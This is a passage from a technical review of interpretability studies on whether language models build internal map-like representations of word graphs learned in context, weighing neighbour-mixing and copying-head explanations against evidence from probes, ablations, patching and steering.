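Park and colleagues suggested that the map appears once the model has linked the words into one connected network. While the network is still in several pieces, the patterns with the lowest energy show only which piece each word belongs to. They found that the context length at which accuracy starts to rise steeply grows as a power of the graph's size. This resembles the transition to a connected network, but they call the analogy loose. In a random walk, the words seen so far always form one connected piece, so the explanation also depends on the model registering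 the links gradually.

### Convergence over context and layers

Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025), in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, developed a theory in which the length of the prompt does matter. (Yang and Tanaka had also worked on the original experiment.) They don't derive what the attention heads do. Instead, they assume that each layer's attention is a mixture of four kinds:

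- attention to occurrences of the current word
- attention to its neighbours on the graph, wherever they occur in the prompt
- attention to all words
- attention to the first token

The second kind of attention, unlike a previous-token head, draws on all neighbours seen so far, in proportion to how often each has occurred. Early in the walk, "math" may have been next to only one of its neighbours, and the counts are uneven. As the walk continues, the proportions stabilise.

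Yang, Tanaka and Hu prove that the hidden states of each word then approach a fixed vector that depends only on the word. At position $k$, their distance from this vector is at most about a constant divided by $\sqrt k$, so quadrupling $k$ halves the bound. This *convergence over context* is a reason to expect the map to become clearer with more tokens, but we can't use an upper bound to predict when the map will become visible.

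Once the hidden states have settled, attention turns the vector $z_x$ of each word into

$$z'_x=\rho_A z_x+\rho_B\sum_y p_{xy}z_y+c$$

where $\rho_A$ and $\rho_B$ are the shares of attention that go to the same word and to its neighbours, and $p_{xy}$ is how the second share divides among the neighbours. The vector $c$ comes from the other two kinds of attention. It is the same for all words, so PCA removes it.

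Every layer now repeats the neighbour mixing. If $\rho_A$ and $\rho_B$ are equal and we ignore the feed-forward layers, the first two components of the six-word ring account for 90% of the variance after one layer, 98.8% after two and 99.9% after three. In the theory, this tendency is called a *low-frequency bias*, because slow patterns outlast fast ones. By the main theorem, the fast patterns become negligible compared with the slow ones as first the context and then the number of layers grow without limit, provided the feed-forward layers don't undo the effect.

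The theory explains several details of the original experiment. "Apple" and "orange" can move apart because the similarity between words on opposite sides of a ring consists largely of fast patterns, which fade. The energy falls but doesn't reach zero because the slow patterns remain. In Llama, the total energy fell from layer to layer, while the energy of the slowest patterns rose.

The theory also explains why Llama's grid is squeezed at the edges. A random walk visits central words more often than corner words, so attention gives the central words more weight. When Yang, Tanaka and Hu included these weights, the predicted grid had the same squeezed edges.

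They also predicted that the model should tolerate errors in the walk. To test this, they replaced 1% of the steps with jumps to random words. With enough context, the model stopped predicting invalid steps. However, an induction circuit would probably pass the same test, because the valid successors of a word soon outnumber the random ones.

The assumption about attention is the weakest part of the theory. In Llama, more than 70% of attention went to the same word, a neighbour or the first token. But attention to the first token can't help build the map, and the neighbours include the preceding word, so this figure also includes attention from the previous-token heads in Arditi's explanation.

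The theory also fits poorly with the ablations. On this task, induction heads do something much like attending to neighbours throughout the prompt, yet the grid survived when Arditi removed 32 of them. Other heads may have done enough of the mixing, or previous-token heads in successive layers may have produced the same averages. To find out, we would have to remove each kind of head at several context lengths and measure the map at each layer. The maps that deteriorated in Lepori and colleagues' models are also hard to reconcile with steady convergence.

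### Two maps in one prompt

Kowalyshyn and colleagues looked for a result that copying could not produce. They alternated 100-token segments of walks on a grid and walks on a ring, using the same 16 words for both. When half the segments came from each graph, PCA recovered both maps in perpendicular directions. They argue that a circuit collecting local transitions would produce a single blend of the two graphs, so the model must also infer their overall structure.

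But neighbour mixing could also produce two maps. In such a prompt, each word's average includes some of its neighbours on the grid and some of its neighbours on the ring. If the words' places on the two graphs are unrelated, a pattern that varies slowly across one graph will look nearly random on the other. Mixing then strengthens the slow patterns of both graphs, and PCA can show them in separate components because they have little in common. The two maps are therefore weak evidence against copying unless they are clearer than neighbour mixing would make them.

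### The map moves when the words do

In another replication, *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, Ransome (2026) found maps for several new graph shapes, one of which seemed to need three dimensions. Ransome then tested whether the map always appears in the same part of the space of hidden states. For each of several walks, Ransome used PCA to find the plane that contains the map, then measured the distance between these planes, which ranges from 0 for identical planes to 1.41 for planes at right angles.

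Across ten walks with the same words in the same places on the grid, the planes were very similar, but they were almost unrelated when both the words and their places changed. Surprisingly, they were also barely aligned when only the places changed. The model therefore doesn't seem to have a fixed set of coordinates in which it places whatever words it is given.

Neighbour mixing predicts this result. In the toy model, the direction that separates the left side of the grid from the right is the sum of the vectors of the words on the right minus the sum of those on the left. Shuffling the words changes both sums and therefore the direction. Ransome also takes the result as support for Arditi's account of where the map comes from.

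However, Ransome disagrees that the map is only a byproduct. Ransome combined the planes from the ten walks into a three-dimensional space that covered 93.3% of their variation, then removed this space from the hidden states during new walks with the same arrangement of words. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing three random dimensions left it at 89.7%.

Ransome also combined this with removing what the post calls copy heads, which seem to be Arditi's previous-token heads, since the accuracies match. Without the top 32, the model scored 28%. Removing the map as well lowered this to 20%, barely above the chance level of 18.8%. When Ransome removed only the top two heads, the losses from the heads and the map also added up, so those two heads can't be the only source of what the map contributes. (The post states that removing induction heads destroys the geometry, but Arditi found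 this only for previous-token heads.)

The drop of 20 points shows that the model uses some information in those three dimensions, but that information may not be a word's position on the grid. According to the neighbour-mixing account, the same dimensions also help to tell the 16 words apart, and an induction head has to recognise the current word before it can find what followed it earlier. Three random dimensions out of 4,096 contain almost none of that information, so removing them is a weak control. A better control would remove three other dimensions along which the 16 words differ just as much.

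## Whether the model uses the map

Researchers can read a grid off a model's hidden states even if the model predicts the next word without using it. Lepori and colleagues call a representation *deployable* in a context if it plays a causal role in the model's response. Otherwise they call it *inert*, however well a probe can decode it. A map could be deployable for continuing a walk and inert for answering a question about it, so researchers need to test each task separately.

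### Moving a word across the map

Park and colleagues tested whether the model uses their map in an appendix. When a walk ended at "apple", for example, they changed the first two principal components of the last hidden state to match the average for another word, such as "sand", and left the rest of the vector alone. If the model uses these components as coordinates, it should then predict a neighbour of "sand". They repeated this in 1,000 prompts, with each of the other words as the target. The table shows how often the top prediction was a neighbour of the target word.

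| Change to the last hidden state | Ring | Grid | Hexagonal lattice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 17% | 7% |
| Random vector | 17% | 16% | 6% |
| Two components | 61% | 57% | 30% |
| Three components | 77% | 68% | 42% |

The first row is nonzero because two words can share a neighbour. On the ring and the grid, changing only two components redirects more than half of the predictions, so the information in them affects the model's predictions. Park and colleagues conclude only that the components have "some" causal role.

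That caution is right, because the same result could occur without a map. If the changed state resembles "sand", an induction head may retrieve the successors of "sand". Park and colleagues also do not report which layer they changed. If it was a late one, the hidden state may already have contained the predicted neighbours, and the change could have overwritten a finished prediction. The experiment is some evidence that the model uses the information in these components, but the model could be either reading positions on a grid or looking up words.

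### An answer a few tokens later

Lepori and colleagues varied when the model had to give its prediction. In one version, they placed the walk at the start of the model's reply, so the model only had to continue it. In the other, they placed the walk in the user's message, and the model had to name a valid next word in its reply, after a few formatting tokens. They tested Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and OLMo 2 with 13 billion, on grids and lines of 16 or 25 words. For each model and graph, they chose the prompt length at which distances between hidden states best matched distances on the graph.

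All four models reliably continued the walk but struggled when they had to answer later. The map was about equally good in both versions of the task and, if anything, slightly better in the delayed one. Walks of 1,500 tokens didn't improve the delayed answers. A poor map therefore wasn't the reason they failed.

A copying mechanism would fail in the same way. When the model continues the walk directly, the last token is "apple", and an induction head can search for earlier occurrences of it. In the delayed version, the last token is a formatting marker, so the model must first fetch "apple" from the end of the walk and then search for what followed it earlier. If the model fetches "apple" only after the layers that contain the induction heads, those heads can't use it.

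A mechanism that reads the map could have the same problem, since the map would have to reach the answer position from the walk early enough for later layers to use it. Lepori and colleagues suggest that making the information available to earlier layers might help. Their result shows that the model makes little use of the map in the delayed task. It is only weak evidence that the map is a by-product in the original task, because a model might use the map there but fail to carry it further.

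### Two steps down the grid

In a harder test, which Lepori and colleagues call *adaptive world modelling*, the model reads a walk and then a few word pairs that follow a rule. For instance, the second word of each pair is two steps below the first on the grid. The model has to apply the rule to a new word. Words two steps apart never follow each other in the walk, so the model can't copy the answer from an earlier pair of neighbours.

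The open models did poorly. Their best grid scores were about 40%, reached on the 16-word grid under both a one-step and a two-step rule. Under a one-step rule, a model that picks a random neighbour of the query would score 33% on that grid and 53% on a line of 16 words.

Even the 40% score on the two-step rule may reflect little use of the map. Only eight of the 16 words have a word two steps below them, and the prompt shows six of these eight pairs. Those pairs and the query account for 13 words, so guessing among the remaining three would be right 33% of the time. For the one-step rule, the prompt shows ten of 12 pairs. A model that picked only neighbours that had not yet appeared as answers would score about 59%, which is more than the tested models achieved.

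Lepori and colleagues tested whether the models failed because they couldn't work out the rule. When the researchers replaced the walk with an explicit list of each word's coordinates, accuracy rose substantially, and some models exceeded 75% on the 16-word grid, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle.

The hidden states of the words in the example pairs also reflected the grid less well than those of the same words in the walk. Neighbour mixing, in which each word's hidden state takes in information from the word before it, predicts this, because the preceding word is always a neighbour in the walk but not in the example pairs. The map therefore looks more like a by-product of reading the walk than like knowledge the model carries over to a new task.

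Lepori and colleagues also tested four reasoning models from 2025: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These did better than the open models, especially on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. With explicit coordinates, both Gemini models scored close to 100%. Telling the models the size of the grid improved their accuracy but didn't make it perfect. A reasoning model can write out which words are neighbours and work from that list, so its score is weak evidence about whether its hidden states contain a map. These scores also don't show what current models can do.

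### The same map, used more

Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, made the task easier by showing the model up to 32 worked problems before the real one. Each worked problem had its own walk, arrangement of fruit names on the graph and solved pairs. Accuracy at finding the word two steps to the right rose in three Qwen3 models on all five graph shapes. Worked problems helped even when their graphs had a different shape from the one in the query.

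More worked problems did not improve the map. Matsutani and colleagues trained a probe that projects the hidden states onto a few dimensions and treats two words as neighbours if their projections are close. The probe's accuracy and the normalised energy hardly changed with the number of worked problems. The map did move, however, since probes trained on prompts with worked problems could not decode the graph from prompts without them.

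The researchers then erased the dimensions that the probe had found, retrained the probe, and repeated this for up to 20 rounds. Erasing these dimensions did more damage, relative to erasing random ones, when the prompt contained worked problems than when it did not. This effect was not significant for Qwen3-8B on the four-by-four grid. A model can evidently represent the same information under two prompts but use it more under one of them.

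This suggests that the model uses what the probe finds, but we don't know exactly what that is. The probe selects dimensions in which neighbours resemble each other, and neighbour mixing creates such a resemblance in almost any direction. If we project the mixed vectors from the six-word ring example onto two random dimensions, a neighbouring pair is closer together than a non-neighbouring pair about 78% of the time. Matsutani and colleagues' baseline of pure noise scores about 50%, because it contains no mixing. Erasing the probe's dimensions may therefore remove copied information about which words stood next to each other. A model would need that information whether it uses positions on a map or finds the route one neighbour at a time.

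The control has the same weakness as Ransome's, since random dimensions contain little that the task needs. Matsutani and colleagues acknowledge that the control doesn't rule out an effect from removing other useful information.

### One blended graph, two maps

A small example of neighbour mixing shows that copying need not give one blended map when walks on a grid and a ring are mixed. Kowalyshyn and colleagues assumed that it would when they mixed such walks.

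Put 16 words on two rings. Neighbours on the first ring are one place apart in a numbered list, and neighbours on the second are five places apart. If half the walk comes from each ring, copying adds to each word the average of its four neighbours, two from each ring. A pattern with $k$ waves around the first ring then grows or shrinks by the factor

$$f_k=1+\tfrac12\cos\frac{2\pi k}{16}+\tfrac12\cos\frac{2\pi\cdot 5k}{16}$$

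| Waves around the first ring | Factor | Variance after mixing |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (one wave around the second ring) | 1.65 | 2.73 |
| 1 | 1.27 | 1.61 |
| 2, 4 or 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

Each pattern except the last comes in two versions, one shifted relative to the other. The first two principal components therefore show the second ring, and the next two show the first, in an exactly perpendicular plane. Averaging the graphs has produced two separate maps. A grid and a ring don't share patterns this exactly, but the example refutes the assumption that a blend must give one map.

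The energy also doesn't support their claim that the internal map and the predictions improve together. For the ring alone, the energy rose slightly as the prompt grew, although a better map should have lowered it.

### Patching a grid into a ring

Kowalyshyn and colleagues also intervened on the model's hidden states. They paired a walk on the grid with a walk on the ring that ended at the same word, ran Llama-3.1-8B on both, and copied the last position's hidden state from one run (the donor) into the other (the patched run). They measured the effect by taking the average logit, or raw output score, of the word's neighbours on the donor's graph and subtracting the average for its neighbours on the other graph. They rescaled the result so that 0 means no effect and 1 means that the patched run matches the donor.

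The effect was 0.60 at layer 16, 0.86 at layer 26 and 0.99 at layer 30. We learn little from the layer 30 figure, because Llama has 32 layers and replacing the last position's state that late almost replaces the output itself. The layer 16 figure is more informative, because it means that by the middle of the network the last position already holds much of what distinguishes the two predictions, though the model could have copied that information there.

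The experiment's best test used connections that never occurred in the receiving prompt. At layer 16, the patched model still scored neighbours joined by these connections 2.8 logits lower than neighbours on the receiving graph. It scored them 0.5 logits higher at layer 26 and 2.0 logits higher at layer 30. Kowalyshyn and colleagues take this as evidence that the model is not replaying observed transitions.

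However, the donor prompt was a 1,400-word walk on its own graph, long enough to use each connection about 58 times on the grid and about 87 times on the ring. The donor run could have copied the right neighbours from its own prompt, and the patch would then have transferred the finished prediction. The result fits both explanations, and ruling out copying would require withholding the connection from the donor prompt as well.

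For *steering*, they averaged the hidden states from 1,000 prompts for each graph, subtracted the ring average from the grid average, and added the difference to the last position in new ring prompts. Scaled to five times its original length, this vector recovered 0.449 of the difference between the two runs. A random vector of the same length recovered 0.019, and one computed from shuffled graph labels recovered nothing. Without scaling, the grid-minus-ring vector recovered 0.087.

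It's tempting to read this as switching the model's belief from ring to grid. But a ring prompt doesn't show how the words connect on the grid, so a stronger belief in the grid wouldn't tell the model which words to predict. The vector may instead weaken the preference for neighbours on the ring. Suppose the score is $+c$ in the grid run and $-c$ in the ring run. Removing every preference would bring it to 0, and the recovered share would be

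$$\frac{0-(-c)}{c-(-c)}=0.5$$

A value of 0.449 is therefore possible even if the model never comes to prefer neighbours on the grid. Kowalyshyn and colleagues also found that connections missing from the prompt were much harder to steer, which fits this reading. The controls still show that the direction is specific and that the model responds to it.

### Learning curves as beliefs

Kowalyshyn and colleagues based their account of belief on Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. That paper treats the model as weighing a concept, such as a particular personality, against its opposite. With $N$ examples in the prompt and a steering vector of strength $m$, the log-odds of the concept are

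$$\log o = a\,m+b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $b$ is the initial leaning, $\gamma$ is the strength of the evidence and $\alpha$ is how quickly further examples lose value. If $b=-6$, $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the log-odds reach zero after 36 examples. Modest steering that adds 2 to the log-odds lowers this number to 16.

Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to Llama-3.1-8B on five personality datasets. Its predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's average answers. The "dual nature" in their title refers to prompting and steering. Kowalyshyn and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that belief updating and induction circuits both contribute, but its experiments don't test for induction circuits or involve a graph.

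A copying head can produce the same kind of curve. If $n$ positions match what the head is looking for, each with an advantage $L$, and $R$ stands for all other positions, the share of attention that goes to the matches is

$$\frac{n e^L}{n e^L+R}=\sigma(\log n+L-\log R)$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that turns log-odds into a probability. The logarithm of $n$ plays the part of the evidence, and $L-\log R$ the part of the initial leaning. Steering that raised $L$ would shift the curve in the same way as steering that changed a belief. A good fit is therefore useful for predicting when behaviour will change, but it doesn't identify the mechanism.

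Kowalyshyn and colleagues added a penalty for complexity to the formula. Listing the connections takes 96 bits for the grid and 64 for the ring, and the fitted penalty was positive, meaning that the model needed more context for the grid. They argue that copying would treat both graphs alike. But a copying circuit that needs several repetitions would also learn the ring sooner, because a 200-step walk makes each possible step about six times on the ring and only about four times on the grid. Two graphs are too few to separate the effect of complexity from that of the number of repetitions.

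### Straighter paths

*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* looks at the path that the hidden states follow from one token to the next instead of at a map of averages. If $v_k=h_{k+1}-h_k$ is the step from token $k$ to the next, the curvature is the angle between successive steps:

$$c_k=\arccos\frac{v_k\cdot v_{k+1}}{\lVert v_k\rVert\,\lVert v_{k+1}\rVert}$$

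An angle of zero means a straight line. *Straightening* is how much the average angle drops from the first layer to a later one. The hypothesis is that a straighter path makes the next token easier to predict by extrapolation.

In Gemma-2-27B, the path of hidden states became straighter in the middle layers for ordinary text than for text with shuffled words. The paths for walks on a grid also became straighter as the context grew. Across five context lengths, straightening correlated with the scores of valid next words ($r=0.99$). However, two quantities that both rise with context will nearly always correlate strongly across five averages, and the study did not test whether changing the geometry changes the predictions.

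Copying the previous token can straighten a path even if the model has no map. If successive words have perpendicular vectors of equal length, the angle between consecutive steps is 120 degrees. If each hidden state also contains the vector of the preceding word, the steps become $e_{k+1}-e_{k-1}$ and $e_{k+2}-e_k$, which are at right angles as long as no word repeats, so the path is 30 degrees straighter. This doesn't explain why straightening increases with context, unless copying also becomes stronger.

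The pattern was different in few-shot tasks such as naming capitals. The fixed text between question and answer became steadily straighter with more examples, but the questions became less straight after the first one. The answers showed no consistent change, even though the analysis included only prompts the model answered correctly. With riddles, the answers became less straight. A model can learn from its prompt without straightening the part of the path where it gives the answer, so straightening is not a general sign of in-context learning.

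The study's strongest evidence against exact copying comes from walks in which four related words stood for each place. For word pairs that never occurred in the prompt, the model favoured the valid words by a margin 2.2 standard deviations larger than with a short prompt, and the path was 0.6 standard deviations straighter.

A map could produce this preference, but so could matching words with similar meanings, because the four words at each place belonged to one familiar category. Repeating the test with four unrelated words at each place would prevent the model from relying on meaning. If it still predicted the withheld pairs, it must have learned from the prompt that the words share a place.

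### A rule in place of a walk

In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) gave models a rule instead of a walk. They told the models that the normal calendar no longer applied and listed the days in a new order. They then read the hidden state at the end of questions about individual days and compared the distances between these states with the distances between days around two rings, one in the stated order and one in calendar order. In the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, the rank correlation was 0.87 for the stated order and −0.03 for the calendar. When the prompt instead arranged the same days in a family tree, the hidden states separated by level in the tree.

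This result seems to contradict that of Park and colleagues because the two studies looked at different positions. At the day's own token, both found the calendar order, which in Park and colleagues' study still occupied the first two components when a new ring linked the days. David and Fomin found the new order only towards the end of the question, where the model prepares its answer.

To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers asked it for the day after a given day, such as Monday, and replaced that day's hidden state with that of another day from the same prompt. In the middle layers of the largest models, the answer always changed to the day following the inserted one, in the new order if the prompt contained the new rule and in calendar order if it didn't. Inserting a random vector of the same length did not have this effect. In the smallest Gemma, the replacement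 worked for 90% of the answers under the new order but never under calendar order.

David and Fomin conclude that the model computes the answer from a map built in context. The experiment rules out a fixed calendar lookup from the weights, but not a lookup in the prompt, which lists each day right before its successor. An induction circuit that received "Friday" in place of "Monday" would find Friday in the list and copy the day listed after it. David and Fomin acknowledge that their patch shows that the model uses the day's identity, but not that it uses the geometric direction that carries the map.

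The ring could even result from such a lookup. Suppose the state at the end of the question contains the vectors of the day in the question and its successor. If these vectors are perpendicular and have length one, the states for consecutive days are 1.41 apart and those for all other pairs are 2 apart, so the days form a ring in the new order. The ring also appeared, more weakly, when the prompt only mentioned a day, which requires the model to retrieve something about that day's place in the list without being asked.

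Longer jumps are a better test of whether the model can use the ring as a map. If it could read positions on the ring, moving four steps might be about as easy as moving one. The two largest models always found the next day in the new order, but their accuracy averaged only 57% and 44% over jumps of one to six days when they had to answer immediately. In the ordinary calendar, they stayed close to 100% at every distance. Reasoning one step at a time raised accuracy in the new order to 100% and 99%. These results favour repeated lookup over reading positions from a map, at least for an order the model has just learned.

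In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) moved hidden states along the shape. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, averaged the layer-28 states for each correct answer, and fitted a curve through these averages. Moving the state along the curve from Monday to Thursday changed the answer to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Moving it in a straight line made the answer jump between days that aren't adjacent, and sometimes made unrelated words more likely than any day.

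Part of this follows from the method, because the curve passes through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday. The reverse experiment is less circular. Wurgaft and colleagues specified a natural sequence of output probabilities and searched for hidden states that would produce it, and the states they found followed the curve. They report the same link for graphs that models learn in context. This is good evidence that the arrangement of the states affects the output. But layer 28 is near the end of a 32-layer model, and the averages group questions by their answers, so the model may already have computed the day by then, whether or not it used a map to do so.
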